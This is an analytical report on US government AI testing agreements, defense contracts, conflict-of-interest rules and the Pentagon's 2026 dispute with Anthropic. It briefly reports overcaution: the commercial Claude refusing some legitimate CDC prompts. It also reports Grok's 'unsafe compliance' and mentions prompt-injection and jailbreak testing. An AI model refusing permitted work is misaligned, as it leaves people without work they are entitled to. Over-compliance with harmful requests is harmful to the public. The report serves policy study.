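Model makers could also reach government agencies through partners such as Palantir, as Anthropic did with its November 2024 deal to offer Claude to intelligence agencies. According to CDAO's July 2025 announcement, the department was already supplying language models through other companies' products, including a platform powered by the software firm Ask Sage and the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. A model maker could therefore gain military users before it had its own contract. The Palantir deal may have helped Anthropic win its award, but it can't be why Anthropic agreed to testing, because the testing agreement came more than two months earlier.

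Lobbying and political ties are harder to assess, partly because they can take many forms. Musk's connections might explain xAI's award, but not the testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed under Biden. Experienced staff are a more plausible cause of both the awards and the agreements. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan had been chief of staff to the secretary of the Army and a senior Pentagon official for special operations. Days before OpenAI's award, its product chief, Kevin Weil, joined an Army Reserve unit for technology executives. People with such backgrounds know how to arrange a testing agreement with one department and a prototype project with another. Their ties could also help a company whose tests went badly.

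Government policy may also have linked testing to the awards. Parham said work on the awards began after Biden issued an order on AI and national security. The date matches the October 2024 memorandum that told the Energy Department to test models for nuclear risks, so officials probably saw testing and adoption as parts of one policy. The memorandum can't explain the first testing agreements, which came two months earlier. The connection may be growing closer, as staff at the testing center, now called CAISSI, have begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That change came too late to affect the 2025 awards.

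OpenAI and Anthropic also had a commercial reason to pursue both testing agreements and defense contracts. Hays reported that AI companies were under pressure to recover some of their enormous costs, and that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all relaxed or clarified their rules to allow military work. Google, Microsoft and Amazon already had federal customers, but the two startups needed to make themselves known in Washington, and either a testing agreement or a defense contract would do that.

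Strong models, experienced Washington staff and a newcomer's need for customers could therefore each have led to both a testing agreement and an award, even if neither affected the other. The most useful case for separating these causes from testing itself would be a company that had strong models, wanted military work, had no testing agreement and failed to win an award. Meta comes closest. It was pursuing military uses of Llama by November 2024, had no agreement and won no award, as would be expected if testing helped companies win. But anyone could download Llama for free, so the Pentagon could build a prototype with it without paying Meta. Nobody has published a list of applicants, which would show whether Meta applied.

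## How testing could help a company win government business

No published rule gives testing partners preference in government purchasing, so any help must have come by less formal routes. Engineers who work with government testers might learn what officials want, gain access to classified facilities, or earn the trust of people who later advise buyers. A company might also advertise its cooperation, or influence the tests that agencies use to choose a product.

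### Learning what officials want

A supplier that knows what worries an agency can start building the right product before the agency invites offers. CAISI's partners are well placed to learn about these worries. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* notes that the center is the government's main point of contact for the AI industry, and a company can infer a good deal from the attacks the center's testers choose. For example, if they spend a week trying to hijack an AI agent, the government is probably worried about hijacking.

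An Army logistics office may want something different, though, and there is no sign that CAISI's staff tell companies what other agencies plan to buy. The best-documented exchange of this kind, the Pentagon's briefings on its missions and plans, was part of the 2025 agreements, so it came after the companies had won them.

The 2026 access framework is a clearer case of companies learning things that outsiders couldn't. The White House doesn't plan to publish it, but invited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to a meeting about it, according to Axios reporting that Techdirt quotes. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had to sue for information about the framework, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. But the invitations don't look like a reward for testing, because Meta and Nvidia were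 invited and neither appears in NIST's announcements of testing partners.

### Clearances and classified facilities

A company generally can't apply for a security clearance for its own offices. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company, on the grounds that its work requires classified information. Its employees then need their own clearances. A company that had already obtained these clearances for a testing project would be ready sooner for a classified sale.

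The NNSA's tests of Claude in a top secret environment are the best-known example of classified testing, but it isn't public whether Anthropic's staff gained any clearances from them. Companies that partner with CAISI would probably gain less, because it leads unclassified evaluations.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, Trump directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI from theft. Officials may run joint red-team exercises, help companies vet their staff, and provide technical support like that given to established defense suppliers. A company with vetted staff and well-protected data centers would probably find classified work easier to take on. This is an inference, since the memorandum doesn't mention clearances and its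 stated aim is to protect the technology.

### Trust between people

Testers and company engineers may work together for months. An official who has seen a company fix an embarrassing flaw overnight might recommend the company to a colleague who buys software. This is plausible but nearly impossible to document, and no official involved in the 2025 awards has publicly cited such a recommendation as a reason.

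Such trust also may not carry far between agencies. In May 2026 the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should test models, according to *Washington Post* reporting cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). A recommendation from Commerce's CAISI might have carried little weight with the spy agencies that month.

Access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had held back because of the model's hacking abilities, was similarly uneven. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the NSA and CAISI had the model, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks, did not. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using it even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had blacklisted Anthropic. Trust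 earned through testing may have helped, but the NSA breaks into foreign networks, so it had an obvious reason to want a model that was good at hacking. xAI also won its Pentagon award without a published testing agreement, so it can't have needed that kind of trust.

### A public mark of reliability

A testing agreement could also work like a safety label, which reassures customers who can't inspect the product themselves. But a label is most useful when the inspector publishes the results and sets a standard to pass. The 2024 overviews included no such standard, and publication has since become less certain. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

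Without published results, a company can advertise only that it has a testing agreement. That may have impressed some buyers in 2025, when only Anthropic and OpenAI could say so. By May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI could say the same, so the claim no longer helped buyers choose among the five.

### Influencing the tests that buyers use

The closest formal link between the government's testers and its buyers is a memorandum of understanding that CAISI and GSA announced on March 18, 2026. It concerns USAi, the platform where federal employees can try different companies' models. Under the agreement, CAISI helps GSA and other agencies develop ways to evaluate models' performance, security and functionality in USAi users' actual work, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026).

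GSA says the practical help consists of software tools, advice on choosing benchmarks and interpreting the scores, and hands-on testing in real federal workflows. The two agencies will also write guidelines and checklists that other agencies can use to assess AI products. CAISI's help also includes tools for measuring how well a product performs after an agency has bought it and staff are using it.

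If the Agriculture Department wanted a model to summarize farm loan applications, it might, without help, pick the one with the best score on a public mathematics test. With CAISI's methods, it could give each model 200 old applications, compare the summaries with those of an experienced loan officer, and check whether a sentence hidden in an application could hijack the model. The results might well determine which company wins the contract.

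A company that already works with CAISI could have an advantage when an agency uses a similar test to choose a supplier, because it knows how the center builds tasks and grades answers. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 had trouble with the testers' tools and may have scored lower as a result. A company that found such a problem in voluntary testing could fix it before the agency's test. NIST says the work with GSA builds on CAISI's "ongoing work with leading AI companies", so some methods may carry over.

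Neither agency's announcement, though, offers credit for having a CAISI agreement or says that GSA will see the results of CAISI's confidential tests. If the guidelines are public, every company can prepare for them. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that GSA didn't respond when a reporter asked what its rubric would look like and whether it would publish its assessments. The agencies' agreement also came too late to explain the Pentagon awards or the OneGov deals of 2025.

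At the same time, GSA was drafting a contract clause that would let the government evaluate a supplier's model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things. Tests like CAISI's could fall under "safety". But the clause would apply to a supplier because of its contract, whether or not it had volunteered for testing.

The Commerce Department's National AI Center could also come to link testing with government contracts. The department opened it in San Francisco in March 2026 to help American AI companies sell abroad, and by July it was also working to introduce them to federal agencies, as Smith (2026) reported in *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*. Moksh Jawa, the department's chief technology officer, said the center could serve as an "evaluative front end" and that Commerce wanted to develop that role with GSA. He presumably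 meant that it would assess companies before agencies spent time on them.

So far this is only an aim. If it is achieved, the department that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities will also recommend AI companies to buyers, and staff doing the two jobs could easily share information. But the center might also make a CAISI agreement less valuable, by giving companies that have no agreement another way to meet buyers.

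### Testing and adoption in the same policy

President Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 made the US AI Safety Institute the industry's main contact for voluntary testing and instructed it to seek early tests of at least two frontier models. It also called on the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to simplify how they buy AI, so that companies without experienced contracting teams could compete.

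That instruction probably encouraged the Pentagon's 2025 awards, but the memorandum didn't make testing a condition of selling.

*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that NSPM-11 replaced Biden's memorandum. The new memorandum gave defense and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt "the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". Officials had the same 120 days to propose standard methods for testing AI in national security work. The purchasing instruction favors companies with advanced models and doesn't mention cooperation with testers.

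### The NSA as tester and customer

Executive Order 14409, from the same week, set up the voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days' early access to covered frontier models. While still building a model, a developer can ask whether it will be covered, and rules protect the developer's trade secrets during the government's review. According to the Federal Register text, the government also helps choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next, so the public may have to wait longer than 30 days.

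Developers can refuse access, but they can't opt out of the NSA's assessment of their models' hacking abilities. The agency can use a classified benchmark, and it may or may not share the results with the developer (Breaking Defense, 2026).

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, also said in August 2026 that "we want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). "Access" could mean using a company's online service, installing a model on government computers, or using it to test classified networks. Defense One cites *New York Times* reporting that the NSA was already trying out Mythos on the defenses of US military networks and assessing whether it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

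NSA testing is the most plausible route from a test to a sale. Most buyers treat a high score on a hacking test as a warning, but the NSA also has a reason to want a model that scores well, and its own employees see the results. However, Kosiba didn't name any companies or say whether a developer had provided an unreleased model, and Defense One could not establish that the program was fully operating.

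The order could also help companies find customers outside the NSA. It calls for guidance that would make it easier for agencies, local governments, rural hospitals and community banks to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Access might be free or heavily discounted, though, and the order provides no new money for it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that participating companies may work more closely with defense and civilian agencies on security. In return, they may face more probing questions about how they build and train their models.

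### Is voluntary access really licensing?

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. Fable 5 was the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). Anthropic withdrew both models altogether, presumably because a company can't easily check the nationality of everyone who uses a chatbot. They returned on July 1.

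The government acted over a claim that someone could jailbreak a model, without notifying customers beforehand or following a formal process, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. Axios reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter to Anthropic. Lutnick's department also runs CAISI. Anthropic had cooperated with CAISI for years as one of its two oldest testing partners, but this did not protect the company.

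OpenAI faced a milder restriction two weeks later, when it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in early July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Adam Conner, who wrote that article for the liberal think tank in August, made the case again in Lawfare in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a "de facto" licensing system. In the August article, he argues that the steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The government sets a secret standard, helps decide who gets early access, and has shown that it can stop a release. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional.

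Like Conner, the June post *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the system involuntary in practice. It came from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors faster technological progress.

Commentators disagree about how much legal power the government has. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes the White House's intervention over Mythos as a request, made without specific authority, that Anthropic could in theory have ignored. That description can't fit the June directive if, as Spencer Fane says, the directive was based on the Export Control Reform Act and carried criminal penalties. Officials may not be able to require advance approval of every model, but they can evidently make it very risky to keep a particular model available.

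Conner is right that the program is less voluntary than the order suggests, but the evidence doesn't show that it amounts to licensing. Under an ordinary licensing system, nobody may release a product without permission. Here, officials instead intervened with two companies in a single month, forcing one to withdraw its models and persuading the other to delay a launch. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and the program leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took the September accord between Trump and six companies as a sign that the country would stick with self-regulation. The unpublished framework could still contain an approval rule, which would prove Conner right.

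Even a true licensing system for releases wouldn't necessarily determine who could sell to the government. The executive order doesn't mention eligibility for contracts. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. None of them requires a company to submit its models for testing before release. Agencies can also make exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements", so the government could keep testing a company's models after it had stopped buying them for ordinary use.

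The program leaves out open-weight models, so making participation a condition of sale would also exclude them. That would be odd for this administration. On the day officials told developers about the exclusion, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called for the whole world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

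Staying out of testing could still hurt a company's sales. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, warns of national security scrutiny and damage to the company's reputation. Restrictions on a model can also disrupt supply. Defense One reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute. A company that stays on good terms with the White House may therefore be able to deliver its newest model sooner, a commercial advantage even though good relations aren't an eligibility requirement.

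### What the conflict-of-interest rules cover

If testing does give companies an advantage, conflict-of-interest rules might be expected to limit it. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), officials have to look for "organizational conflicts of interest", in which a company's other work or relationships could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage over competitors. The Government Accountability Office, which hears many bidders' complaints, sorts these conflicts into three groups:

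- *Unequal access to information.* While working on one government contract, a company sees nonpublic information, such as a rival's prices, that could help it win another.
- *Biased ground rules.* As part of a contract, a company helps to set the requirements for a later purchase and could tilt them toward its own product.
- *Impaired objectivity.* A company has to give the government impartial advice on something in which it has a stake, such as the quality of its own product.

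An official who finds a serious conflict can give all the bidders the same information, require the company to keep the people involved away from its bid, or exclude it from the competition.

Suppose Larkmoor, the imaginary AI company from earlier, signs a testing memorandum with CAISI. Its engineers learn how the center grades agents and suggest a better method, which GSA later uses to choose between Larkmoor and a rival. The rival could complain that Larkmoor saw the test early and helped write it, but it would probably lose. The usual legal tests for both complaints depend on what a company did while performing a government contract, and Larkmoor had only a memorandum. The FAR's long-standing text also lets companies, acting as industry representatives, help agencies refine specifications under government supervision. Larkmoor's objectivity isn't an issue either, since CAISI's staff judge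 the model.

The rival would have a better case if Larkmoor had seen the actual questions GSA planned to use. Under the FAR, officials should also avoid even the appearance of a conflict, so a careful official would replace the questions or show them to both companies. If CAISI had paid Larkmoor under a contract to design the evaluation, the conflict rules would clearly apply and could keep Larkmoor out of the sale.

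These rules don't automatically apply to prototype agreements, which fall outside the FAR. Pentagon officials can write similar protections into an agreement, but redactions make it unclear whether the 2025 agreements contain any.

The gap matters more for those agreements than for voluntary testing, because they require the four companies to advise the Pentagon on adopting AI. Under an ordinary contract, officials would have had to consider whether giving that advice could let the companies bias the ground rules for later contracts or impair their objectivity. Some of the Pentagon's later purchases may come under the FAR, but if it moves straight from prototype to production, there may be no rival bidder to complain.

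## How government business affects safety work

Even if testing didn't clearly help companies win government business, that business could have improved their safety work afterwards, or just as plausibly weakened it. A customer who would suffer from a model's mistakes has a good reason to test it, but a customer in a hurry may skip the test or ask the supplier to remove a safeguard that gets in the way.

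### Why a customer might test more

A government agency that buys an AI model has to deal with the model's errors. Jack Shanahan, the former Pentagon AI chief, told DefenseScoop that the military might use frontier models to analyze intelligence and draft operational plans, and that the consequences would be serious when the models made things up. CAISI's tests for cyberattack and bioweapon skills wouldn't catch most of those errors, so the Pentagon has to look for them itself.

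A contract can also give the customer powers that a voluntary agreement doesn't. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft of its AI contract clause, would let the government run automated tests at any time, using tools the supplier must provide. The supplier would have seven days to report any change that materially weakened guardrails affecting lawful use. An agency could stop using the system until the supplier fixed a problem. GSA substantially revised the draft in June but kept the government's right to evaluate systems, according to PubKGroup. The clause was still a proposal, so it shows only what testing powers a sale could give the government.

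OpenAI says that one sale did lead to new safeguards. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company didn't originally seek a contract for classified systems because its safeguards weren't ready, then worked hard to prepare them. Under the February 2026 agreement, the models run only in the cloud, so the military can't install them on a drone. OpenAI runs software that checks whether users are crossing its limits, and safety researchers with security clearances are involved. On March 2 the two sides added language prohibiting deliberate surveillance of Americans.

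These are real protections if they work as OpenAI describes, but most of them guard against military misuse of its models, a danger created by selling to the military. Outsiders can't verify much of this because the government blacked out the "System Oversight" section of the contract documents it released.

Selling to the government might also help by getting companies into classified facilities, where testers can ask questions that would reveal secrets if asked elsewhere. But the Energy Department's nuclear experts tested Claude in a top secret environment more than a year before Anthropic's Pentagon award, and CAISI's May 2026 agreements allow classified testing without any purchase.

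Finally, a company with a government contract has something to lose if it stops cooperating. Google and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI nearly ten months after their Pentagon awards, which is consistent with sales encouraging cooperation. However, Microsoft signed the same day without having won one of those awards, and NIST attributed the new terms to administration policy. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working closely with government testers before they won anything from CDAO.

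### What happened to the warnings about Grok

GSA tested Grok before its September 2025 deal with xAI, which is the clearest case of a sale leading to a test. After Grok 4 passed, an official told FedScoop that the agency was still monitoring the model and running safety benchmarks.

By February 2026 a GSA team had reached a much less favorable view. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) describes a report that the team sent to senior officials. It found that Grok's failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that without extra protections Grok was too willing to do what users asked. Largely because of safety concerns, GSA kept Grok off USAi, its platform for trying out models, although someone told staff to add xAI's logo to the site. But it left Grok in its purchasing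 catalogue. Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's buying arm, said the agency had followed its established procedures.

The Pentagon had also received warnings about Grok. In November 2024, a classified NSA review found security problems in Grok that it didn't find in other models, including Claude, so some parts of the Pentagon avoided using it. Under Biden, CDAO declined to use Grok at all, partly because xAI hadn't done enough to attack its own model and fix the weaknesses. The Pentagon's responsible AI team later sent memos about Grok's safety up the chain of command. The department still gave xAI an award in July 2025 and later approved Grok for classified systems. Matthew Johnson, who led the responsible AI team, left in February 2026, partly because he was concerned that safety had become an afterthought.

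The Journal relied mostly on unnamed sources, and the officials who approved Grok may have had defensible reasons. Grok was good at imitating an adversary, for instance, which is useful in war games. xAI had also agreed to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic had refused to allow this for its own models.

There is no sign that the testers were lenient with a supplier. The NSA's reviewers criticized a model that their own agency might have wanted, and GSA's team criticized one that GSA was already offering to agencies. Senior officials received the warnings and went ahead. The military had mostly been using Claude, so dependence on Grok can't have been the reason. The officials may have wanted another supplier, especially one that accepted their terms.

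### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

A chatbot's refusals are a safeguard, but they can be a nuisance to a military customer. A chemical defense officer who asks how a nerve agent would spread through a subway has a good reason to ask. A model built for the public may refuse because it can't distinguish the officer from a terrorist.

The Pentagon tried to reduce such refusals in its agreement with OpenAI. The released text of version P00003 requires OpenAI to deliver "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept, OpenAI and the government signed a separate document on February 6, 2026, which indicates that OpenAI agreed to P00003 that day.

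OpenAI says the released text was an earlier draft. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the department had proposed the refusal language and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase was not in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The government hadn't marked any of the released pages as drafts. When The Intercept asked about P00003, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon at first confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days after that, the lawyer said that P00003 wasn't the final version and that the government would provide the correct one later, without giving a date. There appears to have been no report of the correct version's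 release since The Intercept published its account in September 2026.

The February 6 signature shows that the two sides agreed on a version of P00003, but not which text they signed. Bliss's denial leaves some doubt, because a clause could have been in P00003 but not in the later version that replaced it. Evans issued a broader denial, saying OpenAI "never agreed" to such language. The next version, signed on February 27, has a section with the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out everything under it.

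Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, the Pentagon asked it for a model that would rarely refuse. In that case OpenAI declined and kept the contract, which is mildly encouraging. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant few safeguards or none. That may be too strong, because a model could answer the chemical defense officer and still refuse to help with a crime. But the released text doesn't specify which requests the model should still refuse.

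Other government customers have made similar requests. Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to reporting by The Information cited in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, says it has "full discretion" over its own safeguards. GSA's March draft would have barred an AI system from refusing a task because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", although it wouldn't have required the supplier to retrain the model. The draft would therefore have overridden some of the supplier's safety rules, while also giving agencies new rights to test for safety.

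### Asking companies to forecast their own risks

Khlaaf also criticizes the clause in all four 2025 agreements under which companies forecast the risks of future models. She told The Intercept that trusting companies to report the dangers of their own products creates a conflict of interest, and that independent assessments would serve the public better. In her view, the companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have favored risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race.

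A company could have reasons to skew a forecast in either direction. It might play down a flaw that would delay a sale, or exaggerate what a rival country's models will soon do, because alarmed Pentagon officials will buy more AI. Comparing past forecasts with what later models did would reveal some of this bias, but the Pentagon hasn't published the forecasts.

The best argument for the clause is that the companies see a model's abilities develop before any outside tester can try it, and keep some of the means of testing to themselves. In 2025 Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its model *weights*, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Shanahan said the government could do much more with the weights than by just using the model. Without them, it has to rely on the companies for some of its information.

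Shanahan's solution was to combine the companies' own test results with the government's ability to run its own tests. This seems right, and it makes the forecasting clause reasonable as an early warning. If the Pentagon used the forecasts instead of testing the finished models, Khlaaf's objection would be very hard to answer.

### Speed and the Pentagon's test office

Khlaaf objected that the 2025 awards moved too fast for proper testing and argued that the models would probably not meet the usual standards for critical military systems. She accepted that some experimental contracts might not need such tests, but thought these did because CDAO had said it would use the models on critical national security problems. Even an experiment can be risky. For example, if the military trains a model further on secret data, an outsider may be able to extract some of that data from the model's answers.

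The Pentagon's plan to assess risks during prototype work is sensible if the experiments stay small and the results can stop a wider rollout. But more than 1.3 million Pentagon staff used GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, in its first five months (DefenseScoop, 2026). Khlaaf had warned that small errors in routine office work could build up and eventually affect military decisions.

In a January 2026 memo to commanders, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. (*Alignment* is how well an AI system's behavior matches what people intend.) The memo also set a goal of deploying the newest frontier models within 30 days of their public release, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. That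 leaves the military very little time to test a model from scratch. CAISI's tests before release could give it a head start, but only if the Pentagon sees the results and acts on them.

The Pentagon also has fewer independent testers than before. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after failures that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. The office checks whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions, and it reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 people to 46, according to Military Times (2025), on the grounds that some of its work was redundant and slowed weapons delivery. Former defense officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* said the cut might speed things up but also reduce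 independent oversight.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) later examined the effects of the cuts. The testing office's civilian posts, as listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026. The number of programs it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. A letter from Senator Warren's office to Hegseth (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. GAO was also concerned that the armed services might be using rapid prototyping to avoid operational tests. The testing office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programs on one of the fast acquisition routes. By July 31, 2026, the Pentagon had removed the testing office's annual reports from its website.

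AI sales did not cause these cuts, because Hegseth ordered them nearly three weeks before OpenAI's award. There is also no sign that the office was going to test the four companies' models. The cuts matter here because a customer with good reasons to test models can do little without the staff to test them. Some in Congress have wanted the Pentagon to do more. Annett and Giordano note that the House and Senate committees' versions of the 2026 defense bill directed the Pentagon to set up teams to assess and oversee AI models.

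### Testers who don't need the product

CAISI is less exposed to these pressures because it doesn't buy models for soldiers or office workers. Finding that a model is dangerously good at designing pathogens wouldn't delay any CAISI project. A promise to the military about refusals also wouldn't stop CAISI from measuring what a model can do, since NIST says CAISI often gets versions with fewer safeguards or none.

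The separation isn't complete. Staff from other agencies can join CAISI's evaluations, and the Commerce Department both tests and promotes American AI. CAISI also needs the companies' permission to test their models, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. And because it has no power over the Pentagon's purchases, even an honest, independent report on a model may not affect the people buying it, much as the NSA's warnings about Grok didn't prevent the award.

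On balance, the evidence that sales strengthen safety work is limited to tests of whether a product suits the customer. GSA tested Grok for bias because it was considering a deal, and it continued testing afterwards. There is no public example of a sale leading to a new test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. Tests for such abilities began before the Pentagon awards, and there is no public sign that the awards weakened them.

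The evidence suggests that government business tends to weaken safeguards that limit what the customer itself can do. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for fewer refusals, Google reportedly agreed to adjust its settings on request, and GSA proposed to override suppliers' own policies. OpenAI's account of its classified agreement is the main evidence that a supplier can resist this pressure and still make the sale, but the contract text that would confirm it is still secret.

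## Anthropic, a testing partner that the Pentagon barred

Anthropic's early cooperation with government testers did not stop the Pentagon from barring it in early 2026, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for two purposes. Anthropic was one of the first two companies to sign a testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons experts had started testing Claude even earlier.

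### A well-vetted supplier

Anthropic was apparently the first frontier developer to have its models running on the military's classified networks, which it reached through partners, chiefly Palantir and Amazon. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over the ban, described the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The agency that vets defense contractors examined Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance.

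Claude Gov had fewer restrictions than the public version. The military could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but the usage policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy. It couldn't see what the military asked Claude, so it relied on the Pentagon to follow the contract.

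Before March 2026, the Pentagon had not identified Anthropic as a possible supply chain risk. The government's lawyers later pointed to a 2025 incident in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

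### The "any lawful use" clause

In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in the AI strategy of January 9, 2026, which required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. According to *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Lee, Barna and colleagues, 2026), the strategy also redefined "responsible AI" to mean systems that are free from "ideological tuning" and whose suppliers set no limits on their use beyond those in the law. The clause doesn't permit anything illegal, but it lets the government, and ultimately the courts, decide what the military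 may do with a model, without giving the supplier a say.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the two refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written with AI in mind. For example, it might be legal for an analyst to read one person's public posts. A model could read everyone's posts and combine them with other records, and there may be no law against that because nobody could do it before.

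In autonomous warfare, the model would identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack had been met, and launch the strike with no human involved. Anthropic objected to this use because it did not think Claude could do it reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause.

The Pentagon's main worry was that a private company's rules could interfere with a military operation. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but a commander could reasonably dislike having to phone a supplier for permission during a battle.

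### How the talks broke down

Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation would treat Claude as too dangerous to use, while the Defense Production Act would treat it as essential.

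Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as writing advertisements.

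In a March 2 memo, Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat. Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3, while talks were still under way. Michael emailed Amodei on March 4 that "we are very close here", but the two sides never reached a deal.

### Civilian agencies follow the order

On the day of Trump's order, GSA suspended all Anthropic models on its USAi platform and said it stood with the president in rejecting attempts to "politicize" national security work. It also removed the company from its purchasing offerings. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible. The Treasury, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs departments cut off access within days.

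The NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency that had tested Claude, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI, and sent the company stop-work orders. It is unclear whether these orders covered the testing. The agency applied the ban even though it had cooperated with Anthropic on unusually sensitive work for nearly two years.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day of the ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI told The Intercept that the signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions.

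That list is longer than Anthropic's, yet the Pentagon accepted it, probably because the limits work differently. Under Hegseth's January policy, OpenAI's contract should also have an "any lawful use" clause. OpenAI's limits may therefore prohibit only what is already illegal, or they may depend on the company's technical safeguards rather than a contractual right to forbid a lawful use. Anthropic wanted a prohibition that would hold even if the law allowed the use.

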